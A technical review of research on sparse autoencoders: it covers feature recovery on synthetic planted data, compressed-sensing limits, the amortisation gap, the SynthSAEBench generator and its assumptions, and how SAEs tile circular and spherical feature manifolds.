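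The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. If they recovered features strictly in order of frequency, TopK found those that fire on at least one sample in 1,100, while BatchTopK found only those that fire on at least about one in 40. A shortage of examples could explain some of what TopK missed, but not what BatchTopK missed. A feature that fires on one sample in 50 appears 20,000 times in a million samples, which should be plenty. BatchTopK also missed nearly all the features in the equal-frequency data, where none were rare.

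Counting features also makes TopK's result look worse than it is for a typical sample. Under the same assumption, the 43% of features it found produce almost 99% of all firings, while the 9% BatchTopK found produce about 60%.

### Whether the task was solvable

Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Here the list holds the strengths of all $m$ features, of which $k$ are nonzero, and the measurements are the $n$ numbers in the activation. The theory assumes that the solver already knows the directions. For random directions, as Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to $k\ln(m/k)$. A common rule of thumb for L1 minimisation, which looks for the solution with the smallest sum of strengths, sets the constant to 2:

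$$n \gtrsim 2k\ln\frac{m}{k}$$

A sharper calculation is possible. *Living on the edge* (2013) proves that, with random measurements, convex methods such as L1 minimisation switch from failure to success at a number of measurements called the statistical dimension. For a sparse list whose entries are never negative, this is approximately

$$\min_{\tau\ge 0}\;\Bigl[k(1+\tau^2) + (m-k)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(g-\tau,0)^2\bigr]\Bigr]$$

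where $g$ is a standard normal random number. Entries that can be negative require more dimensions. *Phase Transitions in Recovery of Structured Signals from Corrupted Measurements* (2021) credits Donoho and Tanner with locating the transition for the nonnegative case, which applies to all three datasets below.

| Planted data | Features | Active on average | Rule of thumb | Sharper estimate | Dimensions available |
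|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, 2022 | 512 | 5 | 46 | 26 | 256 |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | about 34 | 420 | 250 | 768 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | 203 | 117 | 100 |

Conjecture's data and SynthSAEBench have far more dimensions than they need. Korznikov and colleagues' data has too few by either estimate, but only slightly too few by the sharper one. The number of active features also varies between samples. With 100 dimensions, L1 minimisation can handle about 16, and roughly 22% of the samples have no more than that.

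The planted data has 32 features per dimension, the same ratio as an SAE with 73,728 latents on the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 2B. That ratio alone doesn't make the two equally hard. The planted data is more crowded because many more features are active relative to its dimensions. If Gemma's activations had 73,728 true features with 160 active at a time, the rule of thumb would require about 1,960 dimensions, which is fewer than the model has.

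These thresholds assume random directions and no noise, and the transition is less abrupt in 100 dimensions than in thousands. They also apply only to L1 minimisation. Any 40 of these random directions are linearly independent, so no two sets of 20 features can produce the same activation. An exhaustive search would therefore find the right set, but it would have to check about $5 \times 10^{51}$ sets.

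TopK succeeded in this regime because learning the features' directions doesn't require working out exactly which features are active on each sample. A latent can fire on many wrong samples and still learn the right direction if the other features average out over training.

Most of the features TopK selects are probably inactive. If its encoder had the exact directions and measured the activation along each one, an active feature would give a reading of about 1 on average and an inactive one about 0, both with random interference of about 0.5. Because 3,180 features are inactive, roughly 13 of the 20 highest readings would come from them. Korznikov and colleagues scored only directions, so their 99.9% does not reflect these errors.

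### The amortisation gap

Given a dictionary, sparse coding works out the strengths for each activation separately. An algorithm such as FISTA starts from zero and repeatedly adjusts the strengths to reduce the error, while pushing small ones back to zero. An SAE instead learns a single encoder and applies it to every input. This is called amortised inference, and the accuracy it loses compared with the best sparse solution is the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to find the best solution for every activation.

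An example with three features in two dimensions shows how a gap can arise even with a perfect dictionary. The features' arrows are 120 degrees apart, and at most two features fire at once. Every activation then lies on an arrow or between two neighbouring arrows, so only one set of feature strengths is correct, and L1 minimisation finds it. If feature 1 fires at 1 and feature 2 at 0.4, an encoder that measures the activation along each arrow gets 0.8 for feature 1, because feature 2 lowers the reading by half its own strength. For feature 2 it gets 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the SAE misses feature 2 even though it is active.

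O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that no choice of encoder weights avoids this problem whenever there are more features than dimensions and at least two can fire together. Their argument has three steps:

1. When feature 2 fires alone, latent 1 must stay silent, so feature 2's effect on latent 1 before the ReLU must be zero or negative.
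2. When features 1 and 2 fire together, the encoder adds their effects. Latent 1 must still report exactly the strength of feature 1, so the effect of feature 2 on it must be zero.
3. The same holds for every pair, so each latent must respond to its own feature and to no other. That requires as many independent measurements as there are features, but the activation has fewer dimensions than that.

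The same argument rules out exact strengths from a TopK encoder, because its active latents also report weighted sums of the activation's entries.

Under the theorem, an encoder has a gap if it gets the strengths even slightly wrong for any one allowed combination of features. The theorem doesn't establish how large the gap is. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the theorem is compatible with earlier proofs that a simple encoder detects the right features with high probability, if the features fire at random and the encoder's weights start near the true dictionary. The theorem doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or repeated steps.

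Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that with a million concepts ($m$), 100 of them active ($k$), nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000. Their formula for linear recovery, $\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\ln\frac{m}{k}$, gives about 680 dimensions for the data of Korznikov and colleagues. But it gives about 2,000 for SynthSAEBench, where linear probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974 with 768, so it can greatly overestimate the dimensions needed in typical cases.

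### Richer encoders on planted data

O'Neill and colleagues tested the gap on 16 planted features in 8 dimensions, with exactly three active per sample. They compared an SAE with sparse coding, an MLP encoder (which has an extra hidden layer), and an SAE whose encoder they replaced after training with optimisation for each input. They scored the feature strengths with a version of MCC that correlates each latent's activations with those of its matched feature.

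They separated the two parts of the problem by supplying one of the answers:

- **Known strengths.** They trained the encoders directly on the correct strengths. The best MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE.
- **Known dictionary.** The MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and optimisation for each input scored highest of all.
- **Neither known.** The SAE, the MLPs and the SAE with optimisation for each input all inferred the strengths about equally well, while sparse coding did over 10% better. Both the MLPs and sparse coding learned directions about 10% better than the SAE's.

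The small test is at the limit of what L1 minimisation can solve, since recovering strengths that can be negative requires about 7.9 of its 8 dimensions. A larger test with known strengths had 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, with 20 active, and requires only about 104 dimensions by the same calculation. The MLPs' lead over the SAE was slightly larger there, so the gap doesn't depend on the task being nearly impossible.

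The comparison with sparse coding is harder to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues drew the feature strengths from a normal distribution, so half were negative. Unlike sparse coding, a ReLU encoder cannot output negative strengths, which may explain part of sparse coding's lead. The test in which the methods were given neither the features nor their strengths also used only 2,048 samples, half of them for training.

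Optimising for each input helped a lot with the true dictionary but hardly at all with the one the SAE had learned. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the same pattern in a harder test. They trained SAEs on data in which certain features never fired together, then tested them on data in which those features did. The SAEs did badly, and replacing their encoders with FISTA did not fix this, because the learned directions were substantially wrong. FISTA with the true dictionary recovered the feature strengths almost perfectly at every size they tried. Classical dictionary learning found better directions than the SAEs in small problems, but it also failed when there were many features. They conclude that the main obstacle is learning the dictionary.

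The encoder still matters, since the SAE and the MLPs differed only in their encoders and the MLPs learned better directions. But a richer encoder can also fit the wrong things, as Matching Pursuit SAEs do on SynthSAEBench. The evidence from language models is mixed. O'Neill and colleagues found that on GPT-2 Small, latents with an MLP encoder were easier to describe in words than an ordinary SAE's. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that on Gemma 2 2B, Matching Pursuit SAEs improved reconstruction but did worse than simpler encoders at classifying text from a few latents.

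### Why BatchTopK failed where TopK succeeded

TopK and BatchTopK use the same kind of linear encoder and had the same data, so neither the amortisation gap nor the crowded dimensions can explain why TopK found almost every direction and BatchTopK found three. They differ in how they choose the active latents. BatchTopK can use more latents on some samples than on others, which should have helped because the number of active planted features typically varies by four or five. *BatchTopK*, the post that introduced the method, suggests that this flexibility is the main reason the method reconstructs better on language models.

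Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's simpler mechanism may be more stable, but they do not test this. They also trained the four architectures on SynthSAEBench, with these results:

| SAE | Explained variance, k = 20 | MMCS, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | MMCS, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
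| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

BatchTopK reconstructed the data worse than TopK, although Bussmann and colleagues consistently found the reverse on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. If the loss had favoured wrong directions, as it does when L0 is too low, BatchTopK's worse dictionary should have reconstructed the data better. More likely, the BatchTopK SAEs got stuck in a poor solution or were trained with unsuitable settings. Starting BatchTopK from the true dictionary would help to show whether the problem is the objective, in which case it would drift away, or finding the solution, in which case it would stay there.

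Matryoshka SAEs came last in this table, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found they had the best MCC and F1 on the same benchmark. The two teams used different scores and settings, but such a large disagreement suggests that an SAE's training can matter as much as its architecture.

The table also weakens the claim that reconstruction is uninformative. At $k = 20$, ranking the SAEs by explained variance gives the same order as ranking them by recovery. At $k = 100$, only JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which are nearly tied, swap places.

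Korznikov and colleagues treat TopK's success on the equal-frequency data as an artifact of a simple setting, because on Gemma 2 2B a trained TopK SAE scored little better than versions with parts frozen at or near random values. But they also conclude that such scores are not enough to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. If that is right, the small difference in scores doesn't establish that TopK failed to learn them.

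## SynthSAEBench and the realism of synthetic data

Most planted datasets isolate one difficulty, such as a parent feature and its child, a few correlated features or very crowded directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to combine these difficulties in one large, standard dataset. Anyone can download the synthetic model, train an SAE on it in 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU and compare its scores with published ones.

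### How the generator works

The generator produces each activation in six steps:

1. It draws one number per feature from a multivariate normal distribution. Feature $i$ fires if its number exceeds the threshold $\tau_i = \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $p_i$ is the feature's intended firing probability. A feature with a probability of 1% needs a number above 2.33.
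2. It gives each firing feature a strength of $\text{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal random number.
3. It silences every child whose parent is not firing.
4. If several children of one parent are still firing, it keeps one at random. Siblings are therefore mutually exclusive, as "dog" and "bird" are for a single animal.
5. It multiplies each child's strength by its parent's strength, divided by the parent's average strength. A strong "dog" therefore comes with a strong "golden retriever".
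6. It adds up the features' directions, weighted by their strengths, plus a fixed bias.

Step 1 correlates the firings themselves, whereas Conjecture's procedure correlated only the probabilities of firing. To avoid storing a correlation for every pair of features, the generator builds the correlation matrix from a much smaller one:

$$\Sigma = FF^\top + \operatorname{diag}(\delta)$$

Each feature has a row of $r$ random numbers in $F$, and the more similar two features' rows are, the more correlated the features are. The term $\delta$ raises each feature's variance to 1.

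Steps 3 and 4 make children rarer than intended. To compensate, the generator raises each child's sampling probability beforehand, multiplying it by

$$\frac{1}{p_P}\Bigl(1+\sum_{j}\frac{p_j}{p_P}\Bigr)$$

where $p_P$ is the parent's probability and the sum runs over the child's siblings. Probabilities above 1 become 1.

### The standard model

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Features | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 768 |
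| Firing probabilities | Power law (Zipfian) with exponent 0.5, from 0.4 down to 0.0005 |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees with four children per parent and three levels below the root, covering 10,880 features |
| Correlation | Rank $r = 25$, scale 0.1 |
| Average strength | From 5.0 for the most frequent features to 4.0 for the rarest |
| Standard deviation of strength | Typically about 0.5 |
| Active features per sample | About 34 |
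| Recommended SAE width | 4,096 latents |

The generator assigns features to the trees from most to least frequent, starting with the roots. The 5,504 features outside the trees are therefore the rarest, and the 4,096 most frequent features, which a narrow SAE should learn, all belong to a tree.

In this model, general features rarely fire without one of their children. If the power law is rescaled to end at the two stated limits, the 64th root has a probability of 4.8% and each of its four children 1.8%. To reach that rate, each child would have to fire in 38% of its parent's firings, which is impossible for four mutually exclusive children because the total would exceed 100%. The compensation still raises each child's chance of firing to about 80% when the parent fires, so the chance that none of the four fires is about $0.2^4$, or 0.2%. Step 4 then leaves exactly one child active.

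Most other parents behave similarly, apart from the dozen or so most frequent roots. A typical sample therefore has about eight active roots, most with a chain of descendants down to the lowest level, plus four or five features from outside the trees. This calculation gives 34 active features per sample, 25 of them among the first 4,096, and both numbers match what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report.

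This favors absorption of parents far more than the four-feature absorption experiment did, where the child fired only a fifth of the times the parent fired. The strengths also vary by only about 10%, and children scale with their parents, so the four features in a chain rise and fall almost together. One latent could represent most of a chain. Whether that would be a mistake is debatable, as it was in the toy experiment with fixed strengths.

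### Recovery and reconstruction scores

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five architectures at several values of L0, with five random seeds each. The table shows the averages at two of those values.

| SAE | F1, L0 = 20 | F1, L0 = 25 | MCC, L0 = 20 | MCC, L0 = 25 | Explained variance, L0 = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.746 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
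| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| L1 | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.583 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.675 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

The standard deviation of F1 between seeds is below 0.005 throughout, so noise does not explain the large gaps. Matryoshka SAEs have the best F1 at both settings, but BatchTopK has a slightly higher MCC at an L0 of 20. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the Matryoshka SAEs' drop at low L0 to latents that rarely fire. They reduced the problem with an auxiliary loss that revives these latents separately in each nested dictionary.

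The benchmark's design may favour Matryoshka SAEs. They suit hierarchical features, and every feature that a 4,096-latent SAE should learn belongs to a hierarchy. Their smallest nested dictionary also has 128 latents, the same as the number of root features, and nobody training an SAE on a language model would know to choose that number.

Matryoshka SAEs explain less variance than every other type except L1, but this isn't clearly a defect. Judging from the features' firing rates and strengths, a dictionary with exactly the 4,096 most frequent features and perfect activations would explain only about 76% of the variance, because the other features produce the rest. An SAE that explains much more must be using some latents to fit interference or features that don't have their own latents.

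As L0 rises, recall improves and precision falls. For BatchTopK, the loss of precision outweighs the gain in recall as L0 goes from 20 to 25, even though 25 is the true number of active features among the first 4,096. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to absorption, which reduces the number of latents needed to represent a sample, so the SAE activates latents that should not fire to reach its target L0.

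The linear probes had a mean F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. Part of their lead over SAEs may come from threshold tuning. The researchers tried 499 thresholds for each probe and kept the one with the highest F1, but they counted an SAE latent as firing whenever it was above zero. In a related test, Chanin trained classifiers to detect single features from 16 latents at a time. Accuracy exceeded 99% for almost every SAE, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. That test used equal numbers of positive and negative samples, so the false alarms that lower F1 for a rare feature barely reduced accuracy.

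### Matching Pursuit and the case for richer encoders

To change the amount of superposition, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the 16,384 features and varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for every architecture except Matching Pursuit, for which it rose while MCC and F1 fell.

A Matching Pursuit encoder can do this because, with many latents in the space, one always fits what is left of the activation fairly well. With 4,096 random latents, the best match removes about 1.7% of the remaining variance per step in 768 dimensions and about 5% in 256 dimensions. Over 25 steps, that removes roughly 35% and 73% of the variance, or somewhat less because the best matches are used first. A dictionary that has learned nothing can therefore look much better just because there are fewer dimensions.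 *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates a classical result that Matching Pursuit, given enough steps, reconstructs anything its dictionary can express, which is also true of a wrong dictionary.

This complicates the argument for richer encoders, which rests mainly on the amortisation gap that O'Neill and colleagues proved. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) adds that poor inference might explain why SAEs trained on different runs or models find different features. Both arguments concern how well an encoder uses a dictionary, but during training the encoder also affects which dictionary the SAE learns. If a flexible encoder can reconstruct the data fairly well from many dictionaries, the reconstruction loss puts less pressure on the SAE to learn the correct one.

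A little more flexibility in the encoder can still help. In *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*, a member of the benchmark's team describes leaving Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench. The best result raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the linear probes, and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One of the changes was an encoder based on LISTA, a 2010 method that approximates classical sparse coding in a few steps. The SAE encodes the activation, computes the reconstruction error, and uses it to adjust the latents once, with a weight of 0.3. Using more than a few correction steps, or separate weights for each step, improved reconstruction but made the latents match the true features less closely.

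The encoder accounted for only a few percentage points of the improvement. The other changes included lowering $k$ gradually during training and sorting the Matryoshka latents by how often they fire. The post's author suspects that Claude over-optimised for this synthetic model, and early results on language models were mixed.

In a comment on the post, a reader who had run a similar experiment reported an F1 of 0.989, higher than the linear probes scored, after setting to zero each latent whose removal would barely worsen the reconstruction. The result needs independent confirmation, but such an encoder could in principle outperform linear probes because it isn't linear.

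### How realistic the assumptions are

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how to set the number of features, their correlations, the hierarchy or the amount of superposition to match a language model. They chose the features' average strengths so that activations have about the same length as those in layer 10 of Pythia-160M. This fixes the overall scale, but many different sets of features would produce activations of the same length.

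The power law for feature frequencies has some support, since word frequencies follow one and several researchers expect concept frequencies to do the same, but its exponent and limits are guesses. The rarest features fire on about one sample in 2,000, or 100,000 times in the recommended 200 million samples, so the benchmark hardly tests whether SAEs can learn rare features. When the researchers scaled all the firing probabilities down, Matryoshka SAEs stayed ahead on MCC and F1, and Matching Pursuit SAEs stayed ahead on reconstruction.

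Conclusions about other benchmarks are less stable. Chanin checked whether SAEBench's test of removing spurious correlations ranks SAEs in the same order as MCC. The rank correlation was 0.65 on the standard model, 0.90 when strengths varied 2.5 times as much, and −0.10 when features fired 1.5 times as often. These numbers are rough because each variant had only five trained SAEs, but whether the test looks useful could depend on the choice of synthetic data.

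Concepts in text occur together more or less often than chance, but the benchmark's correlations outside the trees are random and very weak. The underlying normal variables typically have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. If two features each fire on 1% of samples and their underlying variables have a correlation of +0.05, they fire together about 1.4 times as often as chance.

The ablation tests only weak correlations between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the correlation scale from 0 to 0.25, which would give typical correlations of about 0.31 if their generator didn't shrink the whole matrix $F$ whenever any feature's row grows too large. By their formula, this happens at a scale of about 0.13 with this many features, so typical correlations never exceed about 0.08. Within that range, explained variance rose for most architectures, F1 fell slightly and the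 broad ranking stayed the same. These results are little evidence about strong correlations, like the 0.4 that made SAEs blend features in the five-feature experiment.

Changing the rank had almost no effect either. The researchers expected this because they thought rank changed the pattern of correlations but not their strength. Raising the rank from 1 to 100 at a fixed scale does strengthen the typical correlation, from about 0.006 to 0.056, but even the higher value is small.

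**Hierarchy.** Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, which suggests that language models contain hierarchies. SynthSAEBench's regular trees and strict exclusion are guesses. A word can be a noun, start with S and describe an animal, so more specific versions of a concept can occur together. The ranking of SAEs did not change with deeper trees, which had two children per parent and six levels below the root, but those trees contained 16,256 of the 16,384 features. None of the ablations removed the hierarchy or the exclusion, so they don't show whether Matryoshka SAEs would still lead without them.

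The strengths of active features have a standard deviation of about 10% of the mean, which makes active features easy to tell from inactive ones. Varying this assumption changed the ranking of SAEs the most. L1 SAEs normally have the worst MCC, but they had the best when strengths varied widely, and the researchers could not explain why.

F1 fell for every SAE in that test, partly because of how the benchmark counts firings. At the largest standard deviation, 10, the ReLU in step 2 sets about a third of the strengths to zero. Features with zero strength still count as firing under the paper's definition, although they add nothing to the activation and no detector could find them.

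SynthSAEBench chooses feature directions at random and then pushes them apart with a short optimisation, so related features, such as "dog" and "cat", would be no closer together than unrelated ones. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues and the language-model evidence cited in *From Flat to Hierarchical* suggest that trained networks arrange their features less randomly. The benchmark also gives every feature a single direction, which leaves out multidimensional features.

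Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied this assumption only by changing the number of dimensions. It could matter most for Matching Pursuit, which did best on planted trees with overlapping siblings but scored low here, on data without that structure.

Real activations can also have an average that is large compared with how much they vary between inputs. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, divided the length of this average by the overall spread of the activations. The ratio is below 1 in GPT-2 and about 15 in AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, where 72% of the latents in their SAE died. It is about 0.2 in SynthSAEBench, so a large average cannot explain the benchmark's dead latents. Using a small average is reasonable for simulating language models, since Simon and colleagues could train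 SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure superposition by each feature direction's highest absolute cosine similarity with any other, which averages about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would overlap about as much. The billion is an assumption, but the overlap would change little even if that number were far off.

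Interference in a sample also depends on how many features are active. SynthSAEBench has 34 active features in 768 dimensions, and this ratio would match Gemma 2 2B's if about 100 features were active per token in Gemma. That is plausible, since a standard 16,384-latent SAE on Gemma 2 2B has an L0 of 125, but an SAE's trainers choose its L0, so it doesn't measure the true number of active features.

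The variant with 256 dimensions is much harder. L1 minimisation needs roughly 250 dimensions for this many features, even when their directions are known. This variant therefore tests performance at the limit of what is solvable, and it is unclear whether language models are anywhere near that limit.

### An SAE narrower than the truth

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents for 16,384 features because they expect language models to have more features than any SAE has latents. An SAE of this size cannot recover every feature, but a perfect MCC requires only 4,096 exact matches. It is unclear whether an SAE trained to reconstruct its inputs should be expected to find them.

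In a reply under *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*, someone who appears to be the author reports training a 4,096-latent decoder on the features' true activations. Even with this perfect encoder, MCC reached only about 0.87, evidently because minimising reconstruction error pulls the decoder's directions away from the true ones.

Hedging explains part of the gap. Suppose a parent always fires with one of four equally common children, all at the same strength, and the dictionary has no latents for the children. The best direction for the parent's latent then includes a quarter of each child, which lowers the latent's cosine with the parent to 0.89. But only about 1,700 of the 4,096 features have all their children outside the dictionary, so hedging alone would leave the average at about 0.96.

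The chains may explain much of the rest. If a parent always fires with exactly one of its four children and their strengths match, we can subtract any vector from the parent's latent and add it to all four children's latents without changing the reconstruction. The strengths in the benchmark vary somewhat, so the data only weakly distinguish these solutions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see the narrow SAE's imperfect recovery as the problem to solve, and want methods that learn clean features despite the shortage of latents. This is a reasonable research goal, since language-model SAEs may well face the same shortage. But 0.87 is a fairer standard than 1 for existing SAEs. Better encoders and training might raise the Matryoshka SAE's score from 0.79 to 0.87, but going much higher probably requires a different loss.

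The gap between the SAE's width and the number of features is also a guess, and it doesn't fit the benchmark's other assumptions. If Gemma 2 2B had a billion features, an SAE with 65,536 latents would be about 15,000 times too narrow, while the benchmark's SAE is only four times too narrow.

Width may also help explain why Korznikov and colleagues ranked Matryoshka SAEs last on the same benchmark. If they averaged MMCS over all 16,384 features, a dictionary of 4,096 latents could score at most about 0.5, with each latent pointing midway between four features. If so, their best TopK SAE, which scored 0.825, must have been wider than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left TopK out of their comparison, so we can't tell from their results whether TopK would also beat Matryoshka at 4,096 latents.

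## Planted circles and other multidimensional features

SynthSAEBench gives each feature one direction, but some features need more than one dimension. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week lie in order around a circle, so each day has a different direction. An experimenter can plant a circle as easily as a single direction, but it is harder to say how an SAE should represent the circle, because each latent has only one direction.

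### What counts as one feature

A definition of a two-dimensional feature has to exclude pairs of one-dimensional features that fire together, because their activations also spread over a plane. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet one of two conditions. Either the parts are statistically independent, as with latitude and longitude, or the points form a mixture of two separate sets, one of which takes up fewer dimensions. Their example of a mixture is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction. All other features are irreducible.

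The evenly filled square in the four-input toy model is reducible, because the coordinates measured along its sides are independent. A circle is irreducible. Its coordinates depend on each other however the axes are turned. For example, if a point on a circle of radius 1 has a horizontal coordinate of 0.6, its vertical coordinate must be 0.8 or −0.8. The circle isn't a mixture either, because no straight line contains more than two of its points.

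Real features meet these conditions only roughly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close each feature comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, and it is zero if the feature is separable. The $\epsilon$-mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(\lvert v\cdot f + c\rvert < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

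One of their synthetic examples scored 64%, which suggests a mixture, and another scored 18%, which does not. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a perfect circle scores about 22%, because a band just inside the edge covers a long arc. The index is therefore more useful for ranking candidates than for judging a single one.

### Why an SAE tiles a circle

Suppose that $N$ latents point evenly around a circle of radius 1 and only one may fire at a time. Each latent covers an arc that extends $a = \pi/N$ to either side of it. At an angle $\theta$ from the latent, the best reconstruction has length $\cos\theta$ and leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$. The average over the arc is the unexplained share:

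$$\frac{1}{a}\int_0^a \sin^2\theta\,d\theta = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sin 2a}{4a}$$

If two neighbouring latents can fire together, three are enough to bring the error to zero, because every point lies between two of them. But an L1 penalty is still lower with more latents. For a point at angle $\varphi$ from the midpoint of its two neighbours, the neighbours' strengths add up to $\cos\varphi/\cos a$, which averages $\tan(a)/a$ around the circle.

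| Latents on the circle | Unexplained share, one active | L1 penalty, two neighbours active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.3% | 1.013 |
| 24 | 0.6% | 1.006 |

The penalty approaches 1 as the number of latents $N$ grows. For large $N$, the error and the penalty's excess over 1 are both close to $\pi^2/3N^2$, so doubling $N$ cuts them to about a quarter. The gain from adding latents shrinks but never reaches zero, so a wider dictionary keeps adding tiles.

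Each latent used as one of those tiles is unavailable for a rarer feature. Going from 8 to 16 tiles, with one active, lowers the error by 0.037 on each sample that contains the circle, or 0.0046 per added tile. A latent for an ordinary feature of strength 1 removes an error of 1 whenever that feature fires. The eight extra tiles therefore reduce the average error more than eight latents for other features would if those features are more than about 220 times rarer than the circle.

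### SAEs trained on circles and spheres

Engels and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on a single circle. With two latents, both had to fire on every point, and the decoder bias centred the result. With ten, the latents spread around the circle and only some fired on each point. Rotating all the latents together gives an equally good dictionary, so no set of directions is the natural one.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1 SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on the same kind of data. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, such as a circle or a sphere. As the number of latents grew, each fired on a shorter arc of the circle. The total loss fell only slightly, but it didn't level off until dozens of latents covered the circle.

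They then modelled how an SAE should divide $N$ latents among many features. The frequency of feature $i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features that the SAE finds grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

and the features found become a vanishing share of the latents. In one simulation, $\alpha$ was 0.5 and only the most common feature was a manifold. When the loss on that manifold fell slowly enough, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features. Nearly all the other latents went to the manifold.

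A circle is unlikely to cause this. Its error falls as $N^{-2}$ with one active latent, so $\beta$ is 2. Even if the next undiscovered feature is a million times rarer than the circle, the SAE should stop adding latents to the circle at about 190. Higher-dimensional spheres have far more surface to cover. For hollow spheres of dimension 6 to 8, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. If the loss were exactly $n^{-0.05}$, the same million-to-one difference in frequency would put about 30,000 latents on one sphere.

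When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, however, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic and call it probably the strongest argument against the problem.

The encoder probably explains the change. A ReLU latent can fire on a narrow arc of a circle around the origin only if its bias imposes a cut-off, and the width of the arc then depends on the radius, so a narrow tile works at only one radius. With a cut-off at 0.9, the latent fires within 26 degrees of its direction at radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2, and not at all at radius 0.5.

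This reassurance may not extend to the shapes found in language models. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as closer to cones, because an extra direction represents intensity. On a cone, a ReLU latent can use that direction in place of a bias, so it covers the same arc at every intensity. A TopK latent doesn't need a fixed cut-off either, because if the encoder has no bias, scaling up an activation doesn't change which latents respond most strongly. Michaud and colleagues tested L1 and JumpReLU SAEs on filled shells around the origin, so their tests cover neither cones nor TopK SAEs.

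The value of $\alpha$ is just as uncertain. In two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, firing frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which Michaud and colleagues infer an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these measurements would make $\alpha$ negative and put the SAEs well inside the safe regime. Neither estimate is firm, because tiling and absorption change how often latents fire.

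### Which shapes suit which encoder

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (*Projecting Assumptions*, 2025) argue that every encoder limits where a latent can fire, and so which concepts it can isolate. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. TopK keeps only the latents with the largest activations, so the regions where they fire depend mostly on angle. But it uses the same number of latents on every input, even if one concept takes up six dimensions and another a hundred.

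To test the boundaries, they planted clusters of points in two dimensions, each standing for one concept, with some close to the origin and others farther out. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one, the score of a latent that also fires on two other clusters of equal size. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, although its best single latent isolated the outer cluster quite well.

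Whether the ReLU SAEs were wrong depends on what the clusters represent. Under the linear representation hypothesis, two clusters in the same direction but at different distances from the origin are one feature at two strengths, and a single latent should fire on both. They are separate concepts only if the network uses distance to distinguish them, as in the "onion-like" representations.

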